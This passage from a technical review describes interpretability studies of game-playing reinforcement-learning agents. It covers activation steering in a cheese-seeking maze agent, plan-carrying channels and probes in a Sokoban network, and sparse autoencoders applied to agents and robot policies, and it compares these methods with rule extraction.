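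A simpler edit set one activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps along the path to the target. On 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the agent would follow a ten-step path exactly only 1.3% of the time, although it could also reach the target after a detour.

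Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. A third intervention was also one-sided: subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the agent seek the cheese less, but adding it had no effect.

A follow-up, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, extended the work to mazes with several targets. It found that strong negative activations marked regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected the targets. The network didn't develop specialised channels for choosing between targets.

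### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid of walls. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The network in these studies, called DRC, has three convolutional layers with a memory and runs through them three times before each move. Judging by its layer sizes, it has somewhat over a million weights.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, to look for plans. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square, and both did far better than probes trained on the game's input. When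 drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the paths improved when the agent had extra time before its first move.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent plan a longer route than usual. They tested this on 200 specially designed levels for walking routes and 200 for box routes. The agent took the longer walking route and solved the level in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer. It did the same with the longer box route in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases. Adding random directions of similar size had an average success rate of at most 34%.

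Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that single channels already contained the plan, so probes weren't necessary. If a "right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will later be pushed right. These channels keep the position information that one-bit filters discard, so a reader could treat each one as a rule about any box at any square.

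The weights show how the network builds a plan. Suppose a box is in column 3 and its target is in column 6 of the same row, so the agent must push the box right from columns 3, 4 and 5. The first layers activate the "right" channel at column 3, where the box is, and at column 5, beside the target. One set of 3×3 weights extends the chain forwards from column 3 to column 4, while another extends it backwards from column 5. If a chain runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative activation, which the same weights carry back along the chain, erasing the chain. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

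Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channel labels by editing activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. The table shows how often this worked over 10,000 moves:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next action for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5% |
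| Probe direction for agent movement | 20.7% |

The highest figure is the least informative because it comes from channels that feed almost directly into the choice of action. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves where it was pushing one.

Understanding the mechanism also led to predictions that would have been hard to make from behaviour alone. The agent normally takes the shorter of two routes, but nothing in the channels seemed to represent a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent favours shorter routes because their chains join up sooner. When they started the network with two partly built plans, each two squares from completion, it chose a route of 13 squares over one of 7.

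The network trained on 10×10 levels and failed on a 40×40 one because the plan faded as it spread. Making the weights that carry the plan 1.2 times as large fixed this. (The main text gives a factor of 1.4, but the appendix attributes the success to 1.2 and shows 1.4 leaving the plan stuck in a loop.)

This is the most complete of the three accounts, but it has gaps. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Of those 37 channels, 21 have no clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

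The two Sokoban studies provide little evidence about vision, because neither agent had to recognise objects from their shapes. Bush and colleagues' agent received a symbolic grid, and Taufeeque and colleagues' agent received an image with one coloured pixel per square.

### Separating features that share units

Reading single channels works only if each one has a fairly clear meaning. When concepts share units, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, as Friedman and colleagues did for GPT-2. Its encoder turns a layer's activations $h$ into a longer list $z$, and its decoder reconstructs $h$ from $z$. Training minimises

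$$\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\beta$ sets the penalty for using many features at once. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, only a few features are on for any input, even though the original activations needn't be sparse. Take the earlier example in which the ball activates filters 1 and 2, the paddle filters 2 and 3, and the wall filters 1 and 3. An autoencoder that had learned these three patterns would rewrite the activations (1, 2, 1) as "ball and paddle" and (2, 1, 1) as "ball and wall". Converting each filter to one bit made these two cases identical.

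Sparse autoencoders have had limited use on game-playing agents. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained them on the 32 activations at each square of the DRC network and compared their features with single channels and probes. The researchers kept autoencoders that explained over 90% of the variance and had some interpretable features. Taufeeque and colleagues' later account relied on single channels instead, so the autoencoders turned out not to be needed for this network. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards features for predicting the agent's action scores. This keeps features that matter for behaviour, but it may also favour features that represent the agent's next action over ones that describe the situation.

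Another problem is dead features, which never activate and so explain nothing. DuPlessie treats dead features in agents as a separate topic in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*.

Recent work has moved to robot policies that take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained an autoencoder on 500 attempts at robot tasks and looked for features associated with success or failure. The autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which at most 64 can be on at once. Such an association could help predict a failure without showing what caused it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also tests whether the policy uses a feature by steering, which means holding the feature at a high value while the policy runs.

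### How does this compare with rule extraction?

Interventions provide better causal evidence about a network than the fidelity of extracted rules does. ECLAIRE's rules can match a network's actions on nearly every frame without using the same information, whereas blinding the CoinRun agent to saws changed how it responded to them. However, Mini and colleagues chose the activation value +5.5 by trying different values on one maze, and an artificially high activation can push a network into a state it never reaches in normal play. Using activations from another real maze is safer, and doing so had a clear but smaller effect.

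Rule sets have the advantage of giving an action for every frame, even if it is the wrong one, so researchers can measure their fidelity and return. None of the three game studies turned its account into a policy that could play in the network's place, so it is hard to say what share of the agent's decisions each account explains. The accounts also mostly leave out the dense layers, which Odense and Garcez found hardest to describe with rules.

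Studying features also takes more skilled human work. ECLAIRE runs unattended once someone has prepared the data, and people then read the rules it produces. Mini and colleagues looked through 128 channels to find 11, and Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 by hand. Repeating the analysis can take much less work. Once they knew what to look for, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a simple program to label channels, which found similar structures in four more networks trained from different random weights. On the original network, its labels for box and agent channels had an F1 score of 73.7% against the manual ones (F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of relevant channels found).

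### Small networks and simple games

These successes come from simple games, but the networks were not all small. The maze network has about twice as many weights as the standard Atari network. Other conditions were favourable. The Sokoban network's channels line up with the squares of the board, apart from small shifts, while the Atari network shrinks the screen to a 7×7 grid. All three games also used many different levels. Hilton and colleagues changed their network to make it easier to interpret, and found that using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 helped most. This concentrated the object features in one layer instead of several.

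Taufeeque and colleagues reply that the complexity of the explained algorithm also matters. Studies of language models examine much larger networks, but Taufeeque and colleagues think these studies mostly explain simpler algorithms, or explain behaviour only for particular prompts. An explanation based on weights applies to every input. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, which suggests that planning isn't limited to DRC or Sokoban.

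Hilton and colleagues are more optimistic. If the diversity hypothesis is correct, networks should become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied. An agent trained in many settings would then be easier to interpret than one trained on a single Atari game. However, Hilton and colleagues' evidence comes from one game and small networks. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that other architectures and games may produce quite different algorithms, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.
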